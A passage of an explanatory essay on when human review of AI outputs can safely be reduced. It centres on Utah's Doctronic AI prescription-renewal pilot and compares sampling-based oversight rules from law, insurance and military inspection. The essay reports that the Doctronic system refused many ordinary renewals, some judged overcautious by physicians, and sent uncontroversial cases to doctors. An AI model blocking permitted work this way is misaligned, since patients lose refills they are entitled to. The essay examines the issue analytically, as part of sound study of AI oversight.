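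The main objection is that people don't appeal errors they don't know about. The patient whose AI-drafted reply left out a question about pregnancy has no reason to think anything is missing. People also rarely appeal mistakes in their favour, such as a loan they can't afford or approval for a useless operation. Cohen and colleagues themselves cite an algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs because it used past spending as a measure of illness. Those patients could not have seen from their own cases that equally sick white patients were getting more help.

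Suppose people notice 30% of the invented AI's 200 errors in 10,000 cases, and a fifth of those who notice appeal. A reviewer would then see 12 errors and correct about seven, whereas the random review of 1,000 cases caught 12. Appeals are still an efficient use of the reviewer's time. Even if 88 people with no valid complaint also appeal, the reviewer finds about seven errors in 100 cases, compared with 12 in 1,000. Appeals are therefore useful for choosing which cases to review, but they are a poor replacement for the other reviews.

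Cohen and colleagues recognise that wealthier or better-informed people may appeal more often, and suggest free assistants to help the rest. They also suggest fees or penalties to discourage frivolous appeals, but these would tend to deter the people the assistants are meant to help. They concede that there is little direct evidence comparing such systems. California's SB 1120 already rules out this arrangement when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary.

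Appeals work best when someone has the means and motive to look for mistakes. In litigation, the opposing lawyers have both, and they found Sullivan & Cromwell's invented citations. A client who receives an AI-drafted contract usually has no such opponent until a dispute arises, perhaps years later.

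## When has expert review been cut back, and what happened?

Utah has a written plan to reduce doctors' review of an AI system in stages. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew some prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service. In the first phase, doctors check every renewal before release. They will check only a small sample once the system has handled enough patients. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The early results are therefore little evidence of how patients would fare with less review.

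### What Utah and Doctronic agreed

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The parties signed it in October 2025, though the title still includes the word "draft". The office can suspend some state rules so that a company can test a new technology. Doctronic may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It can't start a patient on a new drug, change the treatment or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

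Patients prove their identity and upload a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software checks a national database for a newer prescription, and patients then answer questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If the software finds the renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy. It passes complicated or worrying cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

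The agreement reduces review in three phases. The last two columns of the table are calculations that assume one renewal per patient and five minutes per review. The error limits use the rule of three.

| Phase | Renewals that doctors check | Timing | Doctors' time | Upper limit on the error rate if they find no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | All, for the first 250 patients | Before release | 21 hours | 1.2% |
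| Two | All, for the next 1,000 patients | After release | 83 hours | 0.3% |
| Three | 5–10% each month | After release | Depends on volume | Depends on volume |

Press accounts describe different terms. Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors must check the first 250 decisions in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a similar rule. Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample in the second phase. By contrast, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, refers to the first 250 patients, as the agreement does.

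The signed terms are the best guide, because changing them requires written approval and the state's later statements are consistent with them. In a letter to the state's medical licensing board, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) still said that in the second phase, clinicians would review prescriptions soon after the AI issues them. The department also said that Doctronic must show consistent safety before that phase begins. Doctronic must therefore do more than reach 250 patients to enter the second phase.

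The test would be much stronger if doctors checked 250 renewals in each drug class before release, instead of roughly 250 in total. Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs covers at least nine classes, including heart drugs, blood thinners and psychiatric drugs, so doctors would check at least 2,250 renewals. If 250 patients were spread evenly over nine classes, each class would have about 28, and finding no errors in 28 patients rules out only error rates above about 10%. Many individual drugs would have one patient or none.

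The agreement names several benchmarks for the first phase, including how often the AI approves a request and how often doctors agree with it, but sets no pass mark for any of them. A high approval rate is hard to interpret, since it could come from a good system or from one that approves requests it shouldn't. The agreement also doesn't restart the count of patients when Doctronic changes its software, so doctors could check 250 patients' renewals from one version and Doctronic could then release a different version with less review.

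### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician didn't approve a renewal and asked for more information, a second reviewed the case. Overall, 97% of the AI's recommended renewals were accepted by at least one physician.

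For 1,000 requests, those percentages would mean:

- The AI recommends 720 renewals, and the first physician accepts about 655.
- The second physician accepts about 43 of the other 65.
- Neither physician accepts the remaining 22.

The 97% figure is lenient because a renewal needs only one favourable opinion out of two. If two doctors decided by tossing coins, 75% of renewals would get at least one acceptance. A third doctor tossing a coin would raise that to 88% without making the reviews any better. The second doctor also looked only at renewals the first had objected to, so the figure could not reflect any objections a second doctor might have had to the 655 that the first accepted.

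The first doctor's 91% is also an imprecise measure of accuracy, because asking for more information is different from finding a dangerous error, and experienced clinicians often disagree about what counts as one. The second doctor sided with the AI in most of the disputed cases, which suggests that some of the first doctor's objections were minor. To learn how many, Doctronic could have given two doctors the same random sample of renewals without telling either what the AI or the other doctor had decided.

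Both doctors also judged the renewals from information that the AI had gathered. If the AI had no record of a worrying blood test, the doctors might reasonably approve a renewal that someone with the full record would reject. In a JAMA Internal Medicine article quoted by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues write that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not see. They found no public evidence that Doctronic can see laboratory results or physicians' notes.

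The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Physicians considered 31% of the refusals they assessed overcautious. Utah's AI director, Zach Boyd, also told reporters that the system often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more.

The AI's overcaution limits how much work the later phases can save. If it keeps sending 28% of requests to doctors, and doctors also check 5–10% of the renewals it approves, they will still see about 32–35% of all requests. Making the software less cautious would reduce that share, but the extra approvals would be borderline cases, where mistakes are probably more common. Doctors should check those approvals before release, even if the original system has passed its first phase.

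### What later reporting found

According to Nonalgorithmic, the public radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published figures on 22 October that Doctronic had given the state. Patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, but the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern.

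The AI therefore completed at most about a quarter of all requests, although it had recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the five-month results. The two figures probably have different denominators. Some patients may have abandoned their requests, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list. A company advertising automatic renewals should publish both how often patients get one and how often the AI recommends one when it reaches a decision.

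If the 13 disputed cases came from 600 recommended renewals, the rate would be 2.2%, with a range of about 1% to 4%. The actual number of renewals may be larger or smaller, but 2.2% is close to the 3% of recommended renewals that neither physician accepted in the first five months. Both figures are well above the 1.2% limit that 250 clean cases would have supported.

Doctronic has said that no patient had an adverse event. That is encouraging, but doctors reviewed the renewals in the first phase, so the result reflects both the AI and its reviewers. The 13 disputed renewals are better evidence of what the AI might do alone. Even if 600 renewals led to no serious injuries, the true injury rate could still be as high as one in 200, and some harms take months to appear or are never reported to the company.

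The state began its own review with 10 volunteer clinicians. At five minutes each, checking 600 renewals would take 50 hours, or five hours per volunteer. Checking all 2,317 requests would take about 19 hours per volunteer. That is manageable, and if the volunteers finish, their results should be more credible than those from physicians who work for the company.

### The medical board's objections

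In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Its members called on the state to suspend the pilot, warning that automatic renewals could keep patients on drugs with dangerous side effects or interactions. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the state body overseeing the pilot had five AI specialists and no doctors.

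Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the board, pointed to the blood thinners on Doctronic's list, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Speaking personally, he said that when patients return after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed. An AI that asks good questions could discover some of these changes, but only if patients know about them and report them accurately.

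Utah refused to suspend the pilot. It answered mainly that a licensed physician reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy and that any disagreement with the AI led to further review. The law firm Hooper Lundy quotes the state's conclusion that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care". About three months after launch, an update on the page for the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the reported disagreements on a published risk scale, and none ranked above minor-to-moderate risk.

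That is a good answer to the fear that the AI was already prescribing alone, but a weaker one to objections about the second and third phases, which remove the check before release. The American College of Physicians wrote to the board's chair that clear responsibility and robust oversight were essential before the state considered reducing physician review at all. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, criticised the state's approach in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), subtitled "A Flawed Regulatory Playbook". Bressman doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but told the Associated Press that it should meet standards comparable to those for doctors.

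The state's best argument is that ordinary renewals are often cursory too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a covering clinician may approve a queue of refill requests with little individual review, and that pharmacists can issue some emergency refills from dispensing records alone. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a missed refill can also harm a patient. Comparing Doctronic with a careful doctor who has the full record would therefore hold it to a higher standard than the care many patients receive now.

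But the officials concede that this defence is incomplete. Emergency doctors can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know the patient's history. Treatment for chronic disease, which is Doctronic's main business, also depends heavily on how the patient has changed since the last prescription. Agreement between the AI and the company's physicians is no substitute for a fair comparison, which would give the same follow-up to similar patients who renewed through Doctronic and through their usual clinic.

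After the dispute, Utah set up a joint working group with the board. In its slides, the state also asks the board to help assess how the pilots are performing.

### How much checking does $4 buy?

At the $164 an hour used earlier for a physician, the $4 fee pays for 88 seconds of review. A five-minute review costs $13.67, more than three times the fee, before software, identity checks or support. Checking only 10% of renewals would cut the average review cost to $1.37 per renewal. Full review is therefore affordable as a trial, but not as a permanent part of a $4 service unless someone subsidises it.

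Refusals are also expensive for Doctronic. Medical Economics reports that patients whose requests the AI doesn't clear can get a free video visit. If 28% of requests led to five minutes with a doctor, the average cost would be $3.83 per request, almost the entire fee. Doctronic therefore has a financial reason to make the AI less cautious, as well as to leave the first phase. This doesn't show that either change would be unsafe, but it makes it important that someone outside the company decides when they happen.

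At the current volume, the third phase would save very little physician time. Fewer than 600 renewals were completed in nine months, which is at most 67 a month, and doctors could check each month's renewals in under six hours. A 5–10% sample would contain only three to seven renewals a month. Even if a full year of these samples contained no errors, the true error rate could still be about 4–7%.

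If the disputed cases kept arriving at the same rate, there would be about 1.4 a month. A 10% sample would include one roughly every seven months, and a 5% sample one every 14. The agreement also calls for "structured" sampling but doesn't require random selection, so the company could choose a sample that doesn't give a reliable overall rate. An LLM judge is supposed to review every patient interaction, but it would itself need to be checked against expert opinions.

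Utah could fix this by setting a minimum number of monthly reviews instead of a percentage. Doctors might check every renewal in months with 300 or fewer, and a random 300 in months with more. At five minutes each, the reviews would take at most 25 hours a month, which would cost about $4,100. With 10,000 renewals a month, that would be 41 cents per renewal.

### More pilots with the same plan

Utah approved three more medical AI pilots in October 2026, before KUER published its figures. They cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually operate without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026). The state's partners, including University of Utah Health and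 Intermountain Health, must report back on their tests (KPCW, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the acne service, Nolla Health, also has three stages of physician review and starts at $4.99 a month. That price buys less than two minutes of a physician's time. Issuing a first prescription is harder than renewing one, because no clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug. Good results from Doctronic would therefore be weak evidence of how soon doctors could stop checking Nolla's prescriptions.

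### A law firm and the life insurers

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised the firm Garfield AI to provide legal services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. Much like Doctronic, its founders reportedly planned to check every output at first and later check only a sample.

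The regulator emphasises other safeguards. The software can't propose case law, the client must approve each step, and named solicitors remain accountable for the outputs. Excluding case law removes the task that produced the invented citations in *Mata* and at Sullivan & Cromwell. Removing the most dangerous tasks before reducing review is sensible, and Utah did the same by excluding controlled drugs. But the firm's launch plan is not evidence of how accurate its work is under sampling. A useful public record would give the number of documents checked and errors found, both before and after the change.

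In finance, the closest example with a measured result is life insurers' accelerated underwriting, although it cut medical tests as well as underwriters' work. On average, insurers randomly held out 5.9% of qualifying applicants from the faster route. That is close to Utah's proposed share, but Munich Re could combine more than 33,000 checks to estimate how much the faster route would add to death claims. An insurer may accept that extra cost if it saves more on tests, but a patient who receives the wrong drug doesn't benefit from savings on other patients' reviews.

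### When to reduce review, and when to restore it

Utah's agreement sets patient numbers for reducing review but no error rate for restoring it. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the state can ask for more reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement becomes void if the plan is inadequate. The state can also end the pilot at any time for any reason. These powers are strong, but officials must first notice a problem and decide that it is serious enough to act on.

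The May memorandum shows a more selective way to restore review. Doctors and pharmacists had raised concerns about particular drugs, and officials proposed a different response for each group:

- Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and similar drugs.
- Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before every refill, see a physician at about 90 days, and have a physician review twice a year after that.
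- Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a physician at 60 days and then every three months.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days.

This focuses physicians' time on the cases where harm is most likely, without requiring a visit for every prescription for allergy tablets. It also exposes a weakness in the state's case for the pilot, because the same memorandum says the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet proposes laboratory tests for drugs on the list.

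Factories have long used more exact rules. Under MIL-STD-105E, a US military standard for inspecting batches of supplies, inspectors can take smaller samples after ten batches in a row pass, if production is steady and the samples contained few defects. If one batch then fails, they return to normal inspection. If two out of five batches fail under normal inspection, inspectors apply a stricter test until five in a row pass.

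| Example | Condition for less review | Condition for more review |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's agreement | 250 patients, then 1,000 more, with safety judged by the state | State officials decide that there is a problem |
| Life insurers | Managers are comfortable with the results of early checks | Extra claims cost more than the tests would |
| MIL-STD-105E | Ten batches pass in a row, with few defects | One batch fails |

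A hospital could write a similar rule for AI drafts. After a successful trial with full review, doctors could check a random 100 of each month's 1,000 drafts, and return to checking all of them if four or more in the sample are wrong. With a true error rate of 1%, they would return to full review by chance about once every four or five years. If the rate rose to 5%, they would return to it within one month 74% of the time and within two months 93%.

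These figures assume that doctors notice every error. If they notice only a third, as in the experiment with patient messages, the chance of restoring full review in the first month falls from 74% to about 9%. To make up for this, the hospital would need a lower threshold, a larger sample or better reviewers. At a 5% error rate and seven checks a month, the upper end of Utah's likely sample, even perfect reviewers would see no errors in 70% of months.

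The hospital would also need doctors available when the rule takes effect. Going from 100 reviews a month back to 1,000 raises the work from about eight hours to 83. If those doctors have filled the saved time with appointments, reviews will pile up just when the AI has become less reliable. Oskowitz hopes AI will let doctors manage thousands more patients, which would make this problem much larger. A hospital without enough doctors in reserve could instead switch off the AI for the affected cases until it fixes the fault.
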